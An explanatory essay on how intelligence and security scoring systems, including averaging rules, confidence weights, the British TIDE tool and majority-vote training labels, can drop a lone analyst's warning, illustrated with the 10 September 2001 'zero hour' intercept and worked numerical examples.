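# Keeping minority warnings in view when machines combine analysts' judgments

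## What are these scoring systems, and what counts as a minority warning?

Intelligence agencies collect far more material than their staff can read, so they use software to help decide what people look at first. Some programs score each incoming report. Others use a fixed rule to combine several analysts' ratings into one number, a step called aggregation. Language models have lately begun to draft some of the final text. Network security companies use similar tools to rank their alerts.

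A minority warning is a judgment by one or a few analysts that a threat is real, or more likely than their colleagues think. Many such warnings turn out to be wrong, and an agency that followed up every one would have no time for anything else. But some turn out to be right, and sorting, scoring and summarising can lose one of those without anyone having considered and rejected it.

### One message, from intercept to decision

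On 10 September 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, picked up two messages in Arabic. CBS News' *9/10 Message*, citing anonymous sources, quoted them as "the match begins tomorrow" and "tomorrow is zero hour". NSA translated them on 12 September, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington. The "zero hour" message is the example used here. It had only reached the queue for translation before the attacks, so the later stages described here are hypothetical and their numbers are invented.

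An agency first has to record the call. It chooses which lines and which people to listen to, and a call on any other line never enters the system. The NSA director described this difficulty to Congress in *Statement for the Record* (Hayden, 2002). He said the number of mobile phones worldwide had grown from 16 million to 741 million in the 1990s, while his agency shed about a third of its staff.

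A translator then has to be free to do a first reading. The Joint Inquiry's *Final Report* (2002), the work of the Senate and House intelligence committees, found backlogs of untranslated material and a readiness level of only 30% in the languages that mattered most for terrorism. The first reader has to guess what the words mean, judging who is talking, whether they seem to know anything, and whether some other event explains the phrase, such as the recent assassination of Ahmad Shah Massoud, the leader of Afghanistan's Northern Alliance, which people were bound to be talking about. A reader can also understand every word and still fail to pass the message on. In 2000 the agencies learned that someone called "Khaled" had contacted a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East, but they left part of this out of their reporting because it seemed unrelated to terrorism. The caller was Khalid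 al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, who was living in the United States.

The reader may also grade the message. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) describes the traditional scale, the Admiralty system, which grades the reliability of the source from A to F and the credibility of the content from 1 to 6. The message, in which two unidentified men talk about zero hour, would probably get F6. In the usual version of the scale, F and 6 both mean "cannot be judged", not "false", but software that sorts from A1 downwards will still put the message at the bottom.

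Triage means sorting incoming reports so that only some get human attention, and in practice it overlaps with the first reading. Buncombe (2002), in *US intercepted al-Qa'ida warning on 10 September*, reported that the two messages counted as "high priority" but not "top priority", which would help explain the wait. The order in which reports are reviewed also matters. Hayden raised the questions of whether NSA reviewed its material oldest first or newest first, and whether the order changed at 8:46 on the morning of the attacks, but he didn't answer them in open session.

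Software can now do much of this sorting, and NSA had the idea early. In *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now!*, an article in the internal newsletter SIDtoday, Picone (2006) told NSA staff that an analyst would eventually sort millions of intercepted calls a day and concentrate on the small share that was relevant. The article also described a planned tool that would use analysts' past behaviour to predict which intercepts might interest them. Such a tool would probably do worst on an anomaly, meaning a report that does not fit the prevailing explanation, because analysts who accept that explanation will seldom have opened anything like it. According to *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, NSA's language software now covers more than 90 languages and lets analysts triage millions of intercepts. Today an Arabic message probably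 wouldn't wait two days for a translator, but it might still rank too low for anyone to read the translation.

Suppose the message gets through, and five analysts each estimate the probability that it refers to an attack within days. Four have spent the summer reading similar talk that came to nothing, and put it at 5%. The fifth thinks she recognises one of the voices as an al-Qa'ida planner, and puts it at 60%. Her estimate is a minority warning. She could suppress it herself at this stage by moving her estimate towards the others'.

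If she doesn't, the next step is to combine the ratings. The plain average of the five is 16%, which none of the analysts believes, and a reader can't tell from it that one analyst had a specific reason for alarm.

Published systems often combine features of a report instead of people's opinions, and a similar thing can happen there. *EventHunter* (2025) ranks discussions on hacker forums for security analysts by a weighted sum:

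$$s = w_T T + w_V V + w_R R + w_C C$$

The letters stand for timeliness, relevance, credibility and completeness, each scored from 0 to 1, and each *w* is a weight that the operator can set. If all four weights are a quarter, the "zero hour" message, with 1.0 for timeliness, 0.8 for relevance and 0.1 each for credibility and completeness, scores 0.5 overall. A well-documented report on something routine, with 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 in the same order, scores 0.7 and ranks above it. Early warnings tend to be thin and badly sourced, so a formula like this one with equal weights will tend to rank them lower.

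A score can still give a rare signal a lot of weight, provided somebody thought of that signal beforehand. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) describes a system for ranking computer-security incidents and reports results from 2.64 million incidents across 99,000 organisations. Common features, such as which detector raised the alert, contributed most broadly to the scores. Rarer ones, such as a match with threat intelligence or the involvement of a critical asset, raised a score strongly when present, as the designers intended.

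Escalation means passing a report to someone with the authority to investigate or act, and the escalation threshold is the score above which that happens. If the threshold is 25%, the message is not escalated, because it scored 16%. If anyone dropped it, it was the person who chose the threshold months earlier with no particular message in mind.

A real threat that the system flags is a hit, a real threat that it fails to flag is a miss, and a harmless case that it flags is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 15% would have turned this miss into a hit but produced more false alarms, and there were already many in 2001. The Joint Inquiry counted at least 33 communications that year that NSA had reported as signs of a possible imminent attack. Hayden, who put the summer's warnings at more than 30, testified that none matched an attack. He added, however, that "imminent" could mean "sometime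 in the future" to the people speaking, so some of the warnings may have been about the September plot rather than false alarms.

Reports that clear the threshold are summarized together with many others, and the writer has to leave things out. In the summer of 2001, the general view in the agencies was that al-Qa'ida would most likely strike overseas; the FBI's top counterterrorism official later said he had put the likelihood at 98%. A summary reading "most likely overseas" would have conveyed that view accurately but left out the small but steady flow of reporting about attacks inside the United States. The reader usually sees only the summary, because current tradecraft treats the finished product as its "core deliverable", according to The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*. A machine-written summary may make this problem worse. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*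 (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

Last, an official has to act on the warning. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage told the Joint Inquiry that by September 2001 the US government had already issued nine public or diplomatic warnings that year, five of them global. One more vague message might well have changed nothing. A US official told CBS News that the two intercepts would not have caused alarm even if they had been translated the same day. That is probably right if officials had only the words to go on, but less obviously right if somebody could also have told them who was speaking.

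### Why "low confidence" does not mean "unlikely"

The fifth analyst would probably label her 60% "low confidence." Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how strong the analyst thinks the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment are. US analytic standards separate the two, but people inside and outside the agencies often confuse them.

She might reason that there is a two-in-three chance that the voice belongs to the planner. If it does, she puts the probability of an attack at 85%; if it doesn't, at 10%. Two thirds of 85 plus one third of 10 gives 60. Her confidence is low because the estimate depends on whose voice it is, and nobody has checked. She still judges an attack more likely than not. A voice comparison would move her figure to 85% or 10%, either of which is far more useful to an official than 60%. Her low confidence is a reason to look further, because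 an attack would be grave and the check is easy.

If software multiplies each rating by a confidence factor, with 0.2 for "low", her 60% becomes 12%. The program has then recorded her uncertainty as a forecast that an attack probably won't happen.

The two measures aren't fully independent, either. ODNI (2024), a research paper from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, calls them "separate but not separable" and gives an example with two imaginary countries. "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", held with moderate confidence, makes sense. The paper treats "almost certainly will invade", held with low confidence, as nonsense, since an analyst with weak evidence shouldn't be almost certain. Extreme probabilities in either direction need good evidence, so a judgment of "almost no chance" with low confidence should bother a reader just as much, and it could hide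 a warning.

Part of the confusion comes from the agencies' guidance. The agencies mostly agreed on three levels of confidence (high, moderate and low) but disagreed on the criteria. All of them put the quality of the sources first, and some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. The same factors affect the probability itself, so it is hard to say what the confidence label adds. ODNI's paper also describes an apparent default to "moderate" in most products. Software that treats these labels as measurements may be recording little more than a writing convention.

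### Facts, policy and misconduct

People use "dissent" for several kinds of objection that need different handling. A minority warning is a dissent about facts. The analyst thinks something is true, or more likely than her colleagues believe, and events can show whether she is right. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters and the New York office that Bin Ladin might be sending students to American flight schools to prepare for terrorism. Others could have checked that claim, for instance by counting the students.

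Someone can dissent from a policy without disputing any of the facts behind it. A diplomat may agree with the agencies' estimate of a foreign army's strength and still think that arming its opponents is a mistake. Nobody can score her objection as a hit or a false alarm, or sensibly average it with other people's probabilities, because it is about what the government should want and what risks it should take.

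A complaint of misconduct alleges that someone broke a law or a rule, for example that a manager deleted a report to protect his own earlier forecast. It calls for an investigator independent of that manager and protection for the person complaining. The complaint does not depend on whether the forecast was right.

Real documents often mix factual warnings with policy recommendations. The Phoenix memo set out a suspicion and made four recommendations, including that headquarters consider seeking authority to obtain visa information on people applying to flight schools. An official could reasonably reject that recommendation, on legal grounds or for lack of staff, and the suspicion would be no less likely to be true. The danger is that officials who reject the recommendation will dismiss the suspicion along with it. Managers may also treat a factual warning as disloyalty to a policy, and when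 they do, they stop asking whether it is correct.

### What is publicly known about current use

The fullest recent public account of AI in American intelligence analysis is a speech that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave on 9 April 2026. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reported from the speech that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Ellis said that AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts against tradecraft standards, triage, and flag trends for analysts to review. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts", he said. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

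Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further, describing the report as written with no human involvement. Defense One's weaker wording is safer to rely on because it allows that a person may have chosen the question or checked the result. Semafor also reported that Ellis expects the coworkers to be in all of the CIA's analytic platforms within two years.

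Several of these tasks can affect whether a minority warning reaches the reader. Triage determines what an analyst sees, and the key judgments are the part of a report that a busy official is most likely to read. Even an assistant that only drafts can affect which doubts appear in the first version, and an editor has to notice that a doubt is missing before she can put it back. A check against tradecraft standards could help preserve doubts if the software flagged drafts that failed to explain their uncertainties.

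The agency does not plan to wait for answers to such questions. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, quoted its director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist". Analysts are still working out how to validate and cite machine output, and The Cipher Brief's opinion piece includes how much confidence to place in a machine-generated insight in its list of open problems. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, writes in *Judgment Under tempo* that platforms that reward speed and legibility can make restraint in judgment harder to sustain. He adds that these pressures rarely cause immediate errors, which would make them hard to catch.

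Public sources do not show how any classified system combines analysts' ratings or what thresholds it uses for escalation. The CIA or NSA may average the ratings, weight them by track record or confidence, or let a manager decide. An outsider has to reason from published systems, experiments on groups of forecasters and official inquiries into past failures, all of which are imperfect stand-ins. *EventHunter* scores forum discussions, people in experiments seldom have careers at stake, and inquiries work backwards from a disaster, so they find warnings that came true far more often than ones that didn't.

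## How does combining scores make a lone warning disappear?

Suppose ten analysts read the same intercepted message. Nine put the chance that it refers to an attack at 1%, and the tenth puts it at 40%. A further check, such as comparing the speaker's voice with old recordings, is worth doing if the chance of an attack is above 2%. Whether anyone does it depends on the rule for combining the ten estimates.

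### Where the 2% comes from

A check costs the same whether or not there is a threat, and it pays only if there is one. Call the probability of a real threat *p*, the cost of the check *c*, and the loss that the check would avert *L*. The check is worth making when its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

$$pL > c \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

A check that takes $20,000 of staff time and would avert a loss of $1 million is therefore worth making when the probability of a real plot is above 2%. A terrorist attack usually costs far more than $1 million, which would lower the threshold. But staff who make this check can't make another, so *c* has to include the value of whatever the other check might have found. Checks can also fail. If the voice comparison would expose a real plot only four times in ten, it averts an average of $400,000 per real plot, and the threshold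 rises to 5%.

With a threshold of 2%, a check can be worth making even when an attack is unlikely. At exactly 2%, 49 checks out of 50 find nothing, and the office still breaks even. So the group's number only has to move from 1% to a little over 2% to justify a check, and the tenth analyst doesn't have to persuade anybody that she is right.

### What the common rules do with one dissenter

The plain average adds up the estimates and divides by the number of analysts:

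$$\bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Nine scores of 1% and one of 40% average 4.9%, so the check goes ahead. Averaging is the most popular way to combine experts' forecasts, according to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017). The warning still triggers the check here because the group is small. With 38 colleagues at 1% instead of nine, the average would be only 2% and the check would not go ahead, even if the extra 29 people had looked at the message carelessly.

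The median is the middle estimate when all of them are put in order, or halfway between the middle two if there is an even number of estimates. Here it is 1%, and it would still be 1% if the tenth analyst were certain of an attack. People choose the median because one extreme estimate can't move it. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* that this is an advantage only if the outliers do not lie in the direction of the truth.

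A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest. This protects against typing errors and cranks, but here the highest estimate is the warning, so it is dropped and the other eight average 1%. If the analysts instead take a majority vote, each voting for a check if their estimate is above 2%, the check loses nine to one, and the 40% estimate counts for no more than 3% would have.

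The remaining rules need odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 40% is odds of 2 to 3. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds gives a scale on which 50% sits at zero and the extremes stretch out without limit. The log-odds average works on that scale and then converts back:

$$\ell(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \ell(\hat p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(p_i)$$

In log-odds, the nine analysts are at −4.60 and the dissenter is at −0.41. The average is −4.18, which converts to 1.5%, so nobody makes the check. Very low estimates lower the average a lot, because on this scale the step from 1% down to 0.1% is as long as the step from 50% up to 91%. If just one of the nine had written "one in a million" instead of 1%, the group's figure would have fallen from 1.5% to 0.6%. An estimate of exactly zero would make the result zero whatever everybody else thought, so programs usually raise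 zeros slightly before averaging.

Extremizing means pushing the pooled probability further from 50%, towards 0% or 100%, whichever is closer. One simple way is to multiply the log-odds by a factor greater than one. With a factor of 2, the log-odds go from −4.18 to −8.35, and the pooled probability falls from 1.5% to 0.02%, or about one chance in 4,200.

A weighted average lets some people count for more:

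$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If the nine each have a weight of 1 and the dissenter has a weight of 0.1, the result is 1.4%. She would need a weight of about 0.24 to raise the result to 2%.

| Rule | Group's figure | Check made? | What the dissenter would have to say to reach 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.9% | Yes | 11% |
| Median | 1% | No | No estimate is high enough |
| Trimmed mean | 1% | No | No estimate is high enough |
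| Majority vote | 9 to 1 against | No | No estimate is high enough |
| Log-odds average | 1.5% | No | 92% |
| Log-odds average, extremized by 2 | 0.02% | No | Practical certainty |
| Average, dissenter at one tenth weight | 1.4% | No | 92% |

Each of these rules has a reasonable purpose, and most do well on ordinary forecasting questions. But six of the seven drop a warning that is twenty times the threshold, without anyone having to look at the analyst's reasons.

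### Which way is "extreme" when the threat is rare?

There is a good argument for extremizing, even though it looks perverse in this example. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) illustrates it with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 100%, all equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip, and both flips come up heads, so each expert should put the chance of heads at two thirds. Together they have seen two heads, which makes the right answer three quarters, but any average of their estimates is still two thirds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) concludes more generally that some kind of average is sensible when experts have the same evidence, but that an average understates their combined evidence when each has seen something separate.

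For a rare event, the usual recipe can push the combined forecast in the wrong direction. Pushing away from 50% was right in the coin example because the experts started from 50%. For a rare event the starting point is the base rate, meaning how often such messages turn out to matter. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives an example with rain. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the usual recipe moves the forecast down towards zero. It should go up, because the forecasters have on balance seen signs of rain.

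With a base rate *b* and a factor *a*, the corrected push is

$$\ell(\hat p_{\text{new}})=\ell(b)+a\,\bigl[\ell(\hat p)-\ell(b)\bigr]$$

Suppose that one message in a thousand of this kind precedes an attack. Then all ten analysts, including the nine at 1%, find this message more worrying than usual. Doubling the distance in log-odds between their log-odds average of 1.5% and the base rate of 0.1% gives 19%. The ordinary recipe, with the same estimates and factor, gave 0.02%. But if the base rate were 5%, the nine would have found the message less worrying than usual, and the corrected method would lower the group's estimate to about 0.4%.

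Hanea and colleagues call this correction fascinating in theory but note that in practice the base rate is usually unknown. They pushed the average away from 50% instead, and this was among the best of the 21 rules they compared, though most of the differences were small. The events in their three sets of questions came true 52%, 19% and 26% of the time, so none of the sets resembled a search for one real plot among hundreds of messages. The curve they fitted to the set with the 52% base rate would turn an average of 4.9% into less than one in a million. They would presumably fit a different curve to rare threats, but that requires a set of past cases with known outcomes. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, under its assumptions, a small push away from 50% is more likely to help than to harm. It also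 shows that the push doesn't always help.

Adding up the analysts' evidence can favor the lone analyst over the majority. Suppose the base rate is 1%. Nine analysts who answer 1% have then learned nothing from the message. If the tenth, who answers 40%, has separate evidence and has judged it well, the group's figure should be 40%. If the base rate is 5% instead, each of the nine has found a reason to lower the estimate. If those nine reasons are truly separate, adding them up gives about one chance in four million, even with her evidence included. The ten reported numbers are the same in both cases, so a program that receives only those numbers can't determine how much independent evidence supports the 1% answers.

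### Nine analysts with one source

Suppose that the nine all relied on the same report from a foreign service, which identified the two speakers as cousins planning a wedding. Their agreement then tells an official roughly as much as one analyst's opinion would. If they count as one voice, the average is of 1% and 40%:

$$\frac{1\%+40\%}{2}=20.5\%$$

That is four times the earlier average and ten times the threshold. The log-odds average also rises, from 1.5% to 7.6%, and even the average that gives the dissenter a tenth of the normal weight reaches 4.5%. Extremizing by a factor of 2 still hides the warning, with a result of 0.7%.

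The report about the cousins could be correct, in which case 1% was a good estimate. Counting the nine analysts as one doesn't change how reliable their source is; it only stops the program from counting that source nine times. Real cases usually fall between one shared source and nine separate ones. If the nine had three separate sources among them and counted as three estimates, the average with the dissenter's would be about 10.8%. The dissenter may not be independent either. If her 40% rests on an informant whom all nine have already interviewed and disbelieved, she is only interpreting the same evidence differently, and her estimate should get less weight than an independent one.

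Making the correction requires knowing what information each analyst relied on. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* separates what everyone knew beforehand, what all the experts know but the decision-maker doesn't, and what each expert alone knows. A form that collects only a probability records none of this. The paper also points out that averaging two forecasts counts the prior information twice, since each expert has already included it in their forecast. Averaging ten forecasts repeats that information even more.

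### Weights, and the same doubt counted twice

Designers would cut an analyst's weight to a tenth of normal for low confidence, incoherence or a poor record, each of which sounds fair, but few would do so for disagreeing.

An analyst's confidence can affect the combined score through a label or through the range the analyst puts around an estimate. One of the rules that Hanea and colleagues tested gives more weight to people with narrow ranges, and another to people whose estimates are close to 0 or 100%, on the theory that extreme answers reflect knowledge. Both would tend to favour the nine here, because an analyst who sees nothing unusual in a message can easily write "1%, give or take 1", while one with a fragment of a plot will write "40%, but it could be 10 or 70".

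Coherence weighting gives more weight to people whose probabilities obey the rules of arithmetic. For example, an attack this week can't be likelier than an attack this month, and the chances of an attack and of no attack have to add up to 100%. Someone who contradicts herself probably deserves less trust. But anyone who sees no threat can easily be coherent by answering 1% for this week and 1% for this month. The dissenter, who is revising a complicated picture as she goes, has more chances to contradict herself.

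Track-record weighting gives more influence to analysts with better past results, often measured by the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. Suppose two analysts rated 100 old messages, one of which preceded an attack. The first rated every message at 1%, and his average score is 0.0099. The second rated 95 of them at 1% and five at 40%, including the real one, and her average score is 0.0101. He gets slightly more influence, although he missed the only attack and she would have caught it with four unnecessary checks. Only one in five of her alarms came true, and if she had rated those five messages at 20% instead of 40%, she would have scored 0.0081 and beaten him. Still, her mild exaggeration left her with a worse score than he got for missing the attack. Records on rare threats also take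 a long time to build up. Hanea and colleagues note that measuring people's skill reliably takes many more test questions when they forecast events than when they estimate quantities.

Confidence weights can also discount the same doubt twice. Suppose the tenth analyst puts the chance of an attack at 70% if the translator is right about the recording and 10% if not. She gives the translator an even chance of being right, so her estimate is 40%, halfway between the two. Her doubt about the recording has therefore already lowered her estimate from 70% to 40%. She then properly labels the judgment "low confidence". If the program gives low-confidence ratings a tenth of normal weight, the same doubt also reduces her influence, and the group's figure is 1.4%.

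Discounting once would have been enough. The program could use her 40% at full weight, which gives 4.9%, or use the 70% and halve her weight to reflect the even chance that the recording is good, which gives 4.6%. Applying both discounts, 40% at half weight, gives 3.1%, which still clears the threshold. The double discount pushes a warning below the threshold when the penalty for low confidence is severe, such as cutting her weight to a tenth, or when the warning was near the threshold to begin with.

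Confidence weights make more sense for measurements than for probabilities. A reading from a cheap thermometer should count for less because it doesn't include any allowance for the thermometer's faults, whereas a careful analyst should already have allowed for possible error when choosing a probability. If analysts carelessly overstate their alarms, some extra discount is justified, but its size should depend on how often their past alarms were right, not on a confidence label.

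### TIDE, a British system that learns analysts' ratings

A tool for British military signals intelligence combines several of these choices. Polaris Consulting and the University of Portsmouth built an early version with money from the Centre for Defence Enterprise, and Defence Online described it in 2016 as a proof of concept. The later version is the Team Information Decision Engine (TIDE). *Taking decisions about information value*, published by CREST, a British research centre on security threats, presents TIDE as a response to inconsistency in analysts' decisions, which often differ from those of their peers, from their own earlier decisions and from the rules they claim to follow.

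The fullest account is *Analysis of noise and bias errors in intelligence information systems* (Labib, Chakhar and colleagues, 2022). Field analysts intercept radio traffic and write short reports, each giving the time, frequency, transmitter, receiver and a summary of the conversation. Senior analysts at headquarters rate each report from 1 (no risk) to 5 (very high risk) and send a digest to central command. TIDE helps these senior analysts, who have too many reports to read.

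Each analyst lists names, places and keywords in order of importance, then reads and rates a sample of the reports. The program learns rules from these examples and can apply them to the other reports. Slowinski, Greco and Matarazzo (2012) describe the underlying method, the dominance-based rough set approach, as discovering "if..., then..." rules in a person's past decisions. Saad and Chakhar give the general form of these rules in a chapter of Morais, Fang and Horita (2020), *Group Decision and Negotiation*. In TIDE, one rule might be that if the keyword score is at least 3 and the place score is at least 2, then the risk is at least 4. The method assumes that a report at least as risky as another on every attribute should get at least as high a rating.

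When the rules allow more than one rating for a report that the analyst hasn't read, TIDE shows only the highest. Labib and colleagues chose this to avoid missing critical intelligence, accepting more false alarms as a result. It helps protect warnings, but it works only on features that the program records. If an unusual report contains none of the keywords an analyst has listed, the learned rules are unlikely to rate it highly, and she may never open it.

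The paper is less clear about how the program handles contradictions in an analyst's own ratings. In one passage, when she has rated similar reports differently, the program applies the highest rating to all of them. In the conclusion, it identifies inconsistent judgments and automatically discards them. If she rated one report 5 and a dozen similar-looking reports 1, the first method would raise them all to 5, and the second would discard the 5.

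TIDE then combines the team's ratings, and analysts don't count equally. The weight of analyst *k* on risk level *t* is in proportion to two numbers:

$$w_k(t) \propto \gamma_k \times \alpha_k(t)$$

Here γ is the analyst's "quality of classification" over all levels, and α is the accuracy of her ratings at that level, so someone can count for more on dangerous reports and less on routine ones. Labib and colleagues describe γ as measuring the number of "correct" scores, but "correct" in the weights means consistent with her own ratings. They explain that γ falls below 1 when an analyst breaks the consistency rule, for instance by giving different ratings to two reports with identical attributes. In live use, γ can't measure her track record because, as they acknowledge, the true answers normally emerge only at the end of a mission.

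*Méthodologie de classification multicritère collective* (Chakhar and Saad, 2010) describes an earlier version of the approach. It compares each person's ratings with those of a model fitted to that person, and the more the two differ, the less weight that person's ratings get.

Self-consistency is a poor guide to whose judgment about an anomaly deserves attention. An analyst who rated every report 1 without reading any would be perfectly consistent. Suppose two reports are identical on every attribute that TIDE records, and another analyst rates only one of them 5 because she recognises a nickname that isn't on her keyword list. The program counts this as an inconsistency and lowers her γ.

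### Majority with veto

A risk rating stands for the team, according to Labib and colleagues, only if a weighted majority supports it and no opponent disagrees too strongly. The program multiplies a concordance index *C* by a discordance index *D* and compares the product with a threshold:

$$C \times D \ge 0.75$$

*C* is the combined weight of the analysts who support the rating, from 0 to 1. The printed definition of *D* is the combined weight of those who oppose it, equal to 1 when everybody is against. That definition can't be right, because if all the analysts agreed on a rating of 4, *C* would be 1 and *D* would be 0, and the unanimous rating would fail. If *D* is the weight left over, the product of *C* and *D* is at most 0.25, when the team splits evenly, so no report could ever receive a rating.

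*D* was probably meant to run the other way, from 1 when nobody objects strongly down to 0 when the objection is decisive. This is an inference from what the stated rule is supposed to do. It would also fit the older family of methods reviewed in *Electre Methods*, which use tests of concordance and "non-discordance". The 2010 paper can't confirm it, because that paper has a majority rule but leaves the veto for later work. *Dominance-based rough set approach for groups in multicriteria classification problems* (Chakhar and Saad, 2012) combines a majority with a veto effect. Labib and colleagues take TIDE's procedure from *Dominance-based rough set approach for group decisions* (Chakhar, Ishizaka and colleagues, 2016), which merges individual results into a collective table and then infers rules for the whole group.

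On that reading, when nobody objects strongly, a rating needs three quarters of the total weight. With equal weights, that means six analysts in a team of seven or eight. If nine analysts rate the intercepted message 1 and the tenth rates it 5, support for a rating of 1 is 0.9, well above that threshold. Her objection blocks that rating only if it brings *D* below 0.83, and Labib and colleagues give no formula for how strong an objection must be to do that.

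If she does block it, the message still doesn't get a 5, because support for that rating is only 0.1. Her veto stops the team from calling the message harmless, but it doesn't raise an alarm, and the 2022 paper describes no next step for a report that ends up without a rating. The 2010 version marked unsettled cases with a question mark and sent them back to the people involved for discussion, which might be the most useful outcome for a lone warning.

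The veto also works in the other direction, so one analyst who was sure the message was about a wedding could block the alarm even if the other nine rated it 5. And because the rule requires three quarters of the weight to fall on a single level, it can fail to produce a rating when everyone sees the danger. If four of eight analysts rate a report 4 and the other four rate it 5, neither level has enough weight, even though all eight think the risk is high.

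### What the trials measured

Labib and colleagues tested TIDE on 45 lay volunteers in six groups of seven or eight. The volunteers had to uncover a far-right terrorist attack planned for a Western European city, using 441 simulated reports of radio traffic over five days. Most reports concerned civilians or military police, and only some came from the plotters. One group worked without the learned rules, two had the rules, and three had the rules and could also see the team's combined ratings.

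| Group | Share of reports read and rated | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| No learned rules (one group) | 65% | 0.72 |
| Learned rules only (two groups) | 20% and 21% | 0.83 and 0.85 |
| Learned rules and team ratings (three groups) | 18% to 22% | 0.88 to 0.92 |

The volunteers with TIDE did better while reading less than a third as many reports, a considerable gain for an office that can't keep up. In the one trial that included all three arrangements, effectiveness rose from 0.72 to 0.83 with the learned rules, and to 0.92 when the team ratings were added. But the comparison used a single control group of eight people, none of them analysts, and the expert who designed the scenario also set the "actual" risk levels.

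Effectiveness here means overall accuracy. Labib and colleagues count a rating of 4 or 5 as an alarm and anything lower as no alarm, then divide the number of correct calls by the number of all calls:

$$\text{Effectiveness}=\frac{\text{hits}+\text{correct rejections}}{\text{all ratings}}$$

An accuracy score can hide misses when serious reports are rare. Labib and colleagues don't publish the number of serious reports, but suppose it was 44 of the 441. A program that rated every report harmless would then score 0.90 while finding none of the serious ones. A score of 0.92 would mean about 35 errors, which could all be false alarms or could all be misses among the 44 serious reports. The real result was surely better than the worst case, since the groups with TIDE also read more of the plotters' traffic than the control group. But Labib and colleagues credit the improvement to fewer misses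 and fewer false alarms without giving a separate rate for either, and the miss rate matters most for lone warnings.

They also report on "noise", which is disagreement between analysts or between one analyst's ratings at different times, and "bias", which is consistent error. CREST's *A sea change for intelligence analysis* lists failing to identify a terrorist threat among the harms that noise and bias can cause. That is true when the disagreement is careless. But a lone analyst who is right adds as much to the disagreement between analysts as one who is wrong and equally far from the group, so a tool that reduces noise will reduce both kinds of disagreement.

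The paper measures bias in the team as a whole with Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, and includes the true risk levels as if they were one more analyst's ratings. A higher score is supposed to mean less bias. The paper reports that team bias fell with TIDE, but four of the five groups that used it scored between 0.688 and 0.784, lower than the control group's 0.795. The measure is also weak. Eight analysts who agreed perfectly with one another would score about 0.80 even if their ratings had no relation to the truth, because eight of the nine sets of ratings would match.

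The evidence for TIDE is better at the individual level. Agreement between a volunteer's ratings and the true levels, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.44 in the control group, 0.66 and 0.70 with the learned rules, and 0.81 to 0.87 for those who also saw the team's ratings. Labib and colleagues attribute part of the team-level improvement to people following the crowd, which helped in a scenario where the crowd was mostly right. They scored effectiveness for each analyst separately, so the trials don't show how often the team rating overrode a volunteer who had correctly spotted part of the plot.

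## How is dissent lost before and after the scores are combined?

Every rule in the previous section used the tenth analyst's 40% as an input, but in practice that figure may never reach the rule. The scoring program may have learned from old cases in which colleagues outvoted people like her, or she may lower her own estimate after seeing theirs. If the combined score does reflect her warning, someone still has to summarise it, and increasingly that is a language model.

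### Training on the majority's answer

Many scoring programs learn from old reports that people called annotators have read and labeled, for example as "threat" or "harmless". The program learns patterns that predict the labels. Because annotators often disagree, a project will typically have three people label each report and train the program only on the label that at least two of them chose, without the individual votes.

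Suppose 100 old messages contain the same nickname. One of the three annotators knows that a bomb-maker uses it and votes "threat" every time. The other two have never heard of it and vote "harmless". The majority vote labels all 100 messages "harmless", so the program learns to lower the score of new messages that contain the nickname. If the project had kept the vote shares, each of the old messages would have gone into training with a one-in-three chance of being a threat, well above the 2% at which a check was worth making in the earlier example.

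In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025. They describe majority voting as standard practice and argue that it silences minorities, particularly in subjective tasks such as judging whether a comment is toxic. In one system they discuss, changing whose votes counted altered 14% of the toxicity decisions. They also object that the usual measures of annotation quality reward agreement, so a project can improve its score by dropping an annotator who keeps disagreeing. The review is openly a critique, and much of its evidence concerns offensive language, where there may be no right answer, whereas a warning about an attack eventually turns out to be right or wrong.

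Majority labels also favour whichever group supplies most of the annotators. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares majority labels with those of separate demographic groups and reports that a model trained on majority labels would not learn that some groups see harm where the majority sees none. In an agency, the groups might be desks. If two of every three annotators come from a regional desk and one from counterterrorism, the model will mostly learn what the regional desk finds alarming.

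Split votes can decide a large share of the labels in training data. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, three raters labelled 1,018 photographs that patients had taken before a bowel procedure, and two-to-one votes decided 52.7% of the labels.

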